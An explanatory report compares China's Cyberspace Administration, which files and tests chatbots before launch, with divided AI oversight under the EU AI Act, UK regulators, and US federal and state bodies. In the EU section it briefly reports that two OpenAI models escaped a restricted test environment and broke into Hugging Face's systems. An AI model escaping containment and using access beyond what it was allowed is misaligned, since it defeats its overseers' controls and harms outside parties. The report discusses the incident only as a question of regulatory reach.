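# China's single lead internet regulator compared with divided AI oversight in the EU, the UK and the US

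## China's cyberspace regulator and how it came to oversee AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates what people in China read and post online, how companies handle personal data and, since 2022, the algorithms and AI services that the public uses. It drafts most of the country's AI rules, and a company needs its acceptance before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have no equivalent and split this work among central offices, national authorities, sector regulators, states and courts. Xia Hailong, a technology lawyer in Shanghai, told Quartz in 2021, before China's first algorithm rules took effect, that power over the internet was concentrated in China and scattered in the US and the EU.

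Would other countries do better with a single regulator of this kind? The question matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose possible harms include large cyberattacks, help with building weapons and loss of human control. A lead regulator is the body that writes most of the rules and coordinates the other agencies, though it need not hold all the powers itself. Oversight is concentrated when one body holds most of the authority over AI, and divided when several bodies or levels of government share it.

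Any comparison of the CAC with Western regulators mixes three differences. China concentrates authority in one body. That body began as an office for policing online content, and content still shapes much of what it does. It is also both a state agency and an arm of the Communist Party. Each of these features can exist without the others. A democracy could create a single AI regulator that did not police political speech and answered to a parliament and the courts, and a ruling party could direct a dozen separate ministries. So when the CAC acts quickly or thoroughly, it takes some work to establish whether concentration, content control or party rule explains it.

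### From online content to data

The CAC dates back to May 2011, when the general office of the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the State Internet Information Office. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the new office to the party's propaganda system: its parent was the government face of the party's External Propaganda Office, and the two shared a director. Several agencies were then competing to control the Chinese internet. The new office's task was to unify their efforts to clean it up, to manage online news and government propaganda, and to punish websites that broke the rules.

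In 2014 the party merged the internet office with the staff office of its leading group on cybersecurity, which General Secretary Xi Jinping chaired. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. The body kept its Chinese name, but its English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China.

New laws then extended the CAC's role well beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put it in charge of planning and coordinating cybersecurity work across agencies, including security reviews of network equipment and of data leaving the country. In 2021, the Data Security Law made it responsible for coordinating online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law gave it overall responsibility for privacy.

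None of the three laws was about AI. According to Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University whom Kuo interviewed for *In a League of Its Own*, the CAC interpreted its authority over online content to include the recommendation and generation of content by AI. The titles of the early rules fit that account, since they describe both recommendation algorithms and synthetic media as "internet information services". However, DigiChina judged in 2022 that the CAC's power to make rules on its own remained unclear outside content and cross-border data.

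A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article creates no detailed duties for companies, but it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. A general AI law has been in preparation since 2023, but the government has yet to publish an official draft.

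### One office, two names

Officially, the CAC is "one institution with two nameplates". Under its state name it issues rules, grants licences, imposes fines and meets foreign regulators. Under its party name it is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The party created the commission in 2018 by upgrading the leading group of 2014. Xi chairs it, and it brings together the heads of the main party and state bodies concerned with digital policy, along with the central bank and the military. The CAC runs the commission's secretariat, supplies it with information and carries out its decisions. Creemers told Kuo that this gives the CAC direct access to the top leadership and more political weight than an ordinary ministry. The party name comes first. In 2022 the CAC's website introduced its director, Zhuang Rongwen, as deputy head of the party's propaganda department, then as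 director of the commission's office, and then as director of the CAC. When the State Council set out its own structure in 2018, it placed the CAC among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee. According to DigiChina, outsiders cannot always tell whether the party body or the state body is acting, which affects the office's secrecy and the legal remedies open to companies.

### The AI rules in order

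China has regulated AI one application at a time. The CAC has usually drafted the rules and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories to give them a stake in enforcement.

The first rules covered recommendation algorithms and took effect on 1 March 2022. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Software rather than editors decided what users of these apps saw, which the party considered a threat to its ability to set the public agenda. The rules therefore require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" and manually adjust their lists of hot topics. Other concerns were added as the draft moved through the bureaucracy, so the rules also restrict price discrimination, protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, and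 let users turn off personalised recommendations.

Rules on synthetic media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", took effect on 10 January 2023. They mainly target deepfakes, and they require providers to verify users' real names and conspicuously label generated content that could mislead people. As written, they also cover most of what a chatbot produces, but the CAC had finished them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and soon decided that they were not enough.

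The Interim Measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, and six other bodies co-signed them. Providers must use lawful training data, handle complaints and keep output in line with "core socialist values". An early draft required all output to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee, and Sheehan describes the final version as significantly less restrictive. The measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to services for the public in China and do not cover companies or laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to that public.

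Since 1 September 2025, labelling rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the material must check the metadata and warn users where necessary.

The newest rules cover AI companions, services that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC released a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). It issued the final rules with four other departments on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking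 to a machine, let users leave a conversation freely, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life seems to be in danger. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt.

The companion rules take the CAC some way beyond its original concerns. *China's new AI rules*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the earlier measures as mainly about content safety, algorithms and data, whereas dependence on a chatbot is a psychological harm. The older concern remains, though, as the companion rules' list of banned output begins with threats to national security, subversion and separatism, and emotional manipulation appears much later.

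### How a chatbot gets its number

The recommendation rules also gave the CAC an algorithm registry, which it has used ever since. In a process called *bei'an*, or filing, a provider submits an algorithm or AI service to the CAC and receives a number. Formally, this is a notification. The 2022 provisions give a provider ten working days after it starts a service to file, and the generative AI measures refer back to that procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It reports that, in practice, a second and much harder filing had developed alongside the original one for the generative models behind chatbots. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first" and that the law might follow later.

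A Chinese company that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public must file if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials apply this phrase broadly, to practically every public chatbot and image generator and, by some accounts, to certain products for business customers.

The company begins with the ordinary algorithm filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a two-part online form. The company enters its own details and, once the CAC has approved them, the algorithm's. It attaches a signed commitment, an account of who is responsible for safety, a self-assessment report and a public summary. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this stage was largely a formality.

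Then comes the filing for the model. The company collects a form from the provincial branch of the CAC and assembles a much thicker file:

- a safety assessment report, for which a national standard sets the tests
- the user agreement and privacy policy
- the rules that its staff followed in labelling training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a bank of test questions

Under the Guangzhou bureau's guide, it also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its content filters in place and one without. Officials can therefore examine how the model behaves without the filters, as well as the filtered version that customers will get.

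The provincial office reads the file and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model and tries again. Once the office is satisfied, the file goes to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and runs its own technical evaluation. A service that passes receives a filing number, and the CAC adds it to a public list. The company must then show the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page. According to the Guangzhou account, a service that fails at the national stage has to start the model filing over.

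It is hard to establish how much of this is the same everywhere. Some of the people Bit Wise consulted said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded the paperwork. The Guangzhou guide supports the first account, at least for its province. The interviews also suggest that no company formally fails, and that a company instead retrains its model and repeats the process until the CAC is satisfied or the company gives up.

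Scholars have disagreed about whether this registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, described a system in which many firms merely register their safety assessments with local offices and need no licence. Sheehan, whom Bit Wise also quotes, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For companies that launch their own models, the evidence favours Sheehan. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compared the Chinese and British registers and classed the Chinese one as approval before market entry. The British register covers the government's own algorithms, and no regulator has to approve an entry.

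Zhang's description comes closer to a lighter route called registration. This route is open to applications that use a model another company has already filed, for example through a programming interface, rather than their own. The local branch of the CAC handles the whole process, and the applicant does not have to write a safety assessment report. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive prior approval. That may understate the amount of review, since the Guangzhou bureau asks for most of the same documents and test accounts and checks them before the applicant gets a number.

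The CAC publishes running totals of filed generative AI services and registered applications. Its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, reports 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October. September and October brought 133 of those filings, including one for a companion service, and 224 of the registrations. The total was 190 filings in August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* recorded 796 filings and 481 registrations at the end of February 2026. Registrations almost doubled in the next eight months while filings grew by a little over half, so a rising share of China's AI products enters by the lighter route of registration, built on models that the CAC has already examined. The totals include only successful applicants, and the CAC does not publish how many others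 are still waiting or have given up, so a refusal rate can't be calculated.

### What the CAC can do to a company

Its most effective sanction is to withhold the number, because a public chatbot cannot lawfully launch without one. App stores must also check that a companion service has completed its safety assessment and filing before they list it. Shenzhen rewards registration with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly US$150,000) per algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues.

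The penalties in the AI rules themselves are mild. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the final measures on generative AI dropped the draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first order the provider to fix the problem, and they can suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. The companion rules brought back small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a provider that will not comply or whose breach is serious. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, if the violation has endangered someone's life or health and done harm. The authorities can also publicly rebuke the company, summon its head for a talk, stop it from signing up new users or order it to close the service.

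Heavy fines come from the data laws. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) for breaching the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. During its investigation, the CAC also halted new sign-ups and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps, though DigiChina doubted that it had clear legal authority for either step. The companion rules now expressly provide for a halt to new sign-ups. An AI company that mishandles personal data could be punished under the same laws as DiDi, so it could face heavier penalties than the small fines in the AI rules.

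The CAC's national office decides the most important cases, including DiDi's, and leaves most enforcement to local branches. The branches vary in competence, and Creemers ranks those in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong among the most powerful. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped filing, failed to label their output or spread false information. In June it opened a website where the public can report violations.

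## How the EU, the UK and the US divide the work

In the EU, the UK and the US, a company can release a general chatbot to the public without first getting a regulator's acceptance. The EU comes closest to having a lead regulator, but only for AI models and some of the products built on them. The UK leaves AI to regulators that Parliament created for other purposes. In the US, the main legal duties specific to frontier developers come from the states.

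### The EU's single supervisor for models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained software, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3, and a system is the product built on it that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A model that can do many tasks and go into many products is a "general-purpose AI model". The most capable of these count as having systemic risk, either because they reach a defined level of capability or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them.

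*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the EU's enforcement system as a hybrid. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Its new powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Four articles of the Act set out these powers.

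Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider (European Commission, consolidated text). The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before any evaluation, it must consult the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. The Commission may ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

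Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. Ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, is itself an offence. For a large developer, the 3% limit is far above the fines in China's AI rules.

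The AI Office can therefore order a model off the market but, unlike the CAC, has no general power to block a model's release. The Act also regulates little of what happens inside a laboratory. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

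A right to demand information is also of limited use to a regulator that does not know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026).

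### Who writes the EU's rules, and who staffs the office

The AI Office enforces duties set in law by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission can amend certain details, including the thresholds for systemic risk, through delegated acts, but either the Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months. The CAC has more freedom over its rules because it drafts them itself.

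The AI Office also issues guidelines and oversees codes of practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code for general-purpose models, while Meta did not, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The Commission could once approve these codes through an implementing act, a form of binding EU regulation. The 2026 amending law removed that option, on the reasoning that the codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

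These are large powers for a small staff. In July 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 people, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the team that handles regulation and compliance. The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in late September. The figures of 36, 38 and about 40 are close enough that they probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

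Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units are expected to gain about 40 posts during 2027, though Soares adds that the EU's 2027 budget still has to provide for them. The amending law calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but the jobs the Commission had advertised by August were contract positions. The panel of 60 independent scientists can supply some of the missing expertise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

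### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Much of it delays or simplifies duties, including those for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. It also moves substantial authority over finished products from member states to the AI Office.

The office now has sole authority over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or by another company in its corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that count as one themselves. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, because of their reach.

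The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. They usually supervise companies that only use someone else's system, too.

The legislators justified the change by citing coherence, effectiveness and the reach of the systems concerned. Without the change, the Commission would have supervised a company's model while up to 27 countries supervised the chatbot built on it. A national authority that suspects a breach can still ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't.

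For these systems, the AI Office has wider investigative powers than Articles 91 to 93 give it over models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although national law may require a judge's authorisation first. They can order a company to keep its data and explain how its system works. To force compliance, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The articles on models contain no comparable right to enter a developer's offices. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model can therefore face an inspection over the chatbot, while one that only licenses its model to others is less exposed to inspection.

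The Omnibus also contains one form of approval before launch. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk system before sale, and the AI Office has authority over that system, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. It must delegate the testing to accredited private or public bodies. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently fall under this kind of assessment. Ordinary chatbots, the main focus of China's filing procedure, do not.

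Even within the Commission, more than one team may deal with the same product. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok, its built-in chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. It did so under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security notes in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so the same platform team is now involved alongside the AI Office. Under the Omnibus, officials may use information gathered under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments.

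### Twenty-seven countries for everything else

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale in each member state, oversee most other AI systems. Under the AI Act they can obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They also accept complaints from the public. Fines for a prohibited practice, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Separate national notifying authorities accredit the organisations that assess high-risk products before sale. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions.

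If a German start-up builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's duties for the model, and a German authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both. The EU supervises models centrally and leaves most uses to national authorities, but since the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most of a large developer's own products.

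The EU's divided oversight is still taking shape. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities and name a single point of contact for the Commission and other countries. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contacts for eight of the 27 member states. The Commission marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. The contacts were very different kinds of body. Italy had chosen its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Lithuania its communications regulator and Ireland its enterprise minister.

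Some governments have appointed authorities that do not yet appear on the Commission's list. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) compares national laws and official decisions in 30 European countries (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Its database lists 72 bodies with a role under the Act, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Two-thirds of the countries divided enforcement among existing regulators for fields such as data protection, finance and telecoms. About 27% relied mainly on one body, as Spain did with its new AI supervision agency, and the rest had not settled on a structure. Some democracies applying the Act have therefore preferred a single national AI regulator.

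Until the high-risk rules apply, these national authorities mainly enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated material.

### The UK's existing regulators

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In a March 2023 white paper, the government chose not to create an AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. A regulator's powers over an AI company therefore depend on older laws about online content, personal data, competition or product safety.

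The communications regulator, Ofcom, has the strongest powers over what chatbots produce. These powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from certain legal but harmful material. Parliament set these duties. Ofcom writes codes of practice on how to meet them, and a minister lays the codes before Parliament.

Ofcom can require a company to provide information, attend interviews and pay for a report by an outside expert. It can make the company test or demonstrate its systems while officials watch remotely, and it can inspect premises. After finding a breach, it can order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is more than three times the AI Act's limit for model providers. In serious cases, Ofcom can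 ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Executives can be prosecuted if their company fails to comply with certain information demands.

Parliament designed the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, so the Act covers a chatbot only if it works like a service the Act regulates. Ofcom explained which chatbots this includes in an open letter to online services in November 2024 and in later guidance. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output, or bots they have made, with other users, or if it searches several websites or databases to answer a question. If a chatbot can generate pornography, its provider must use age checks to keep children out. The Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, does not search and cannot produce pornography.

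In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation of X, which the Act clearly covered, over sexualised images of real people that Grok had produced and users had shared on the platform. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of the way the Act applied to chatbots. Whether the software fell within Ofcom's remit could therefore depend on where a person used it.

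That February, the government announced that it would close the loophole by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to make every chatbot provider meet the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The change would extend Ofcom's oversight to more chatbots, but only for illegal content. It would not give Ofcom a general power to test a frontier model for, say, the ability to evade human control.

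Other regulators cover other parts of the same companies' work. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand information, carry out compulsory audits and order a company to stop using personal data. Its fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 it opened its own investigation of X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees financial firms that use AI, and the medicines regulator oversees makers of medical software.

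Four UK regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum plans joint research and helps its members avoid giving conflicting advice. It has no legal powers and cannot overrule its members, so it is a much weaker coordinator than a lead regulator would be.

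The UK body with the most expertise on frontier models, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons, and they examine how well safeguards hold up against attack. Developers have given it early access to important models by agreement. In late 2024, for instance, the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

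The institute can publish its findings and report problems to the developer and to ministers, but it cannot order a company to change a model or delay a launch. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, and such a law could have given the institute's work legal force. British testing of frontier models still depends on developers' cooperation, whereas the AI Office can demand access and fine a provider that refuses.

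### Federal agencies in the US

The US has no general federal AI law either. Its broadest consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a 1914 statute that now bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. The ban covers AI companies that lie about what their products can do or break their own privacy promises. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used that second power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, about chatbots that act as companions.

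The FTC has limited power to fine companies. For a first unfair or deceptive practice, it normally has to seek an order telling the company to stop. It can obtain civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company then breaks the order or has broken certain rules or statutes. Congress added one such statute in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has been able to enforce that duty since May 2026.

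Sector agencies have firmer powers over particular uses. The Food and Drug Administration must authorise many AI medical devices before they go on sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of unsafe vehicles, including their driving software. A hospital device that runs a version of a frontier model may therefore go through stricter advance checks than the model itself.

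The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US federal body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like the British institute, it has worked with developers through voluntary agreements, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It develops tests and standards and studies national security risks such as cyberattacks. NIST writes technical standards but has no general authority to punish companies that ignore them.

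President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A duty created by executive order is easier to end quickly than one passed by Congress.

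In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. A president cannot create a regulator with its own powers just by announcing one. A task force can coordinate agencies and direct their attention to a problem, but to fine a developer or order a model off the market, it would have to rely on powers that an agency already has or that Congress gives it. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that senators proposed a body with such powers in September, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

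### The states, and Washington's attempts to restrain them

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety policies and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. California does not approve models before release, and the law gives no state agency a power like the AI Office's to demand access to a model and evaluate it.

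New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the leading American developers do business in both states, these laws affect the whole industry, even though neither legislature can make national policy.

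State attorneys general can also act without an AI law, because every state has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can use to investigate and sue companies, much as the FTC does. In August 2025, forty-four attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026 over the Grok images. By then, regulators in Brussels, London and Sacramento were all dealing with Grok's behaviour, each under a different law.

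The federal government has tried to reduce the states' role. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. The order also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether federal rules could override them.

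An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court has to agree that the federal rule conflicts with the state's or occupies its field. The order therefore also called for legislation that would exempt certain state laws from preemption, including those on child safety. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that combined preemption with a request not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. That would remove some of the state regulators without creating a national one to replace them. A bipartisan House proposal in June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

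### Who can act against a frontier developer

Many bodies can investigate a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for mishandling data or misleading customers, but far fewer have legal powers over the dangers of the frontier model itself. The EU's AI Office has such powers, including the power to evaluate a model and have it withdrawn. In the US, California's attorney general can enforce a developer's safety and reporting duties, and New York's authorities are due to gain similar powers in January 2027. The two national testing bodies, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, have technical knowledge but can test models only with the developers' consent. China's CAC can keep a model from the Chinese public, although its filing process grew out of concern about content.

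The table compares the four systems by power.

| Power | China | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rules | The CAC drafts most of them, and other ministries co-sign | Parliament and Council; the Commission can amend some details | Parliament; Ofcom writes codes for online safety | State legislatures for frontier safety; Congress and federal agencies for particular harms and uses |
| Demand information | CAC and its local branches | AI Office for models and developers' own products; national authorities for most other systems | Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and other regulators in their own fields | FTC, sector agencies and state attorneys general |
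| Test frontier models | CAC, as a condition of public launch | AI Office, with a legal right to access | AI Security Institute, by agreement | CAISI, by agreement |
| Approve a public chatbot before launch | CAC, through filing | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Order changes or withdrawal | CAC | AI Office for models and developers' own products; national authorities for most other systems | Ofcom can order changes to services under the Online Safety Act; a court can restrict access | Courts and agencies under consumer or sector law; no general federal power over frontier models |
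| Fine | Up to 200,000 yuan under the companion rules; far more under data laws (DiDi paid about 8 billion yuan) | Model providers: €15 million or 3% of turnover. Prohibited practices: €35 million or 7% | Ofcom: £18 million or 10% of revenue. Information Commissioner's Office: £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | California: up to $1 million per violation of its frontier law. FTC: over $50,000 per violation of an order or certain rules |

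## The case for one lead regulator

Supporters of a lead regulator want one body to have both technical knowledge of frontier models and legal power over their developers. Neither the UK nor the US has such a body at national level. The supporters' argument does not depend on China's political system.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed the general trade-offs, drawing on the history of treaties on trade, the environment and weapons. They treated centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. A central body would have more political power and cost less to run and take part in. But it could be slow to set up and bad at adapting, and states might refuse to join if its rules were strict.

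The paper is about international bodies, so not all of this applies to a national regulator. Unlike a state, which can stay out of a treaty, a company has to obey the law of any country it sells in, though it can still leave that market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a book chapter on British AI policy, warns that developers might leave the UK, a fairly small market, if it asked for things they were not already doing.

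### Scarce experts and reusable tools

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and AI companies employ a growing share of them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect such people to be the scarcest resource for any American oversight body. Cihon and colleagues point out that if several bodies do overlapping work, each has to hire its own machine-learning specialists. If the EU divided its 36-person evaluation unit among the 27 member states, each would get one or two people, hardly enough to evaluate a frontier model.

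*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts a very steep learning curve for the national authorities that supervise AI systems in the EU, because they must apply technical, regulatory and human rights expertise to the same complicated cases. In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues told the Irish government that a central AI authority could build up this expertise in one place, but conceded that dividing the work might give better access to knowledge of particular sectors.

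That concession matters more for some products than for others. A regulator needs to know about hospitals to judge a diagnostic tool, but testing whether a general-purpose model can break into computer networks doesn't require knowledge of any particular industry. A single regulator would also have few developers to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that the government could assess so few faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

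A regulator that stays in charge can also reuse the tools it has built. Sheehan makes this argument about China's algorithm registry, which he calls "regulatory scaffolding". Each new rule can require an entry in the existing registry, and officials can change the registration form as they learn what information they need.

Officials also learn from discussing filings with companies. When CAC staff first held these meetings, they reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details, and company representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because they show a regulator which skills it has to teach its staff or hire. An agency that handles an AI case only every few years would learn much more slowly.

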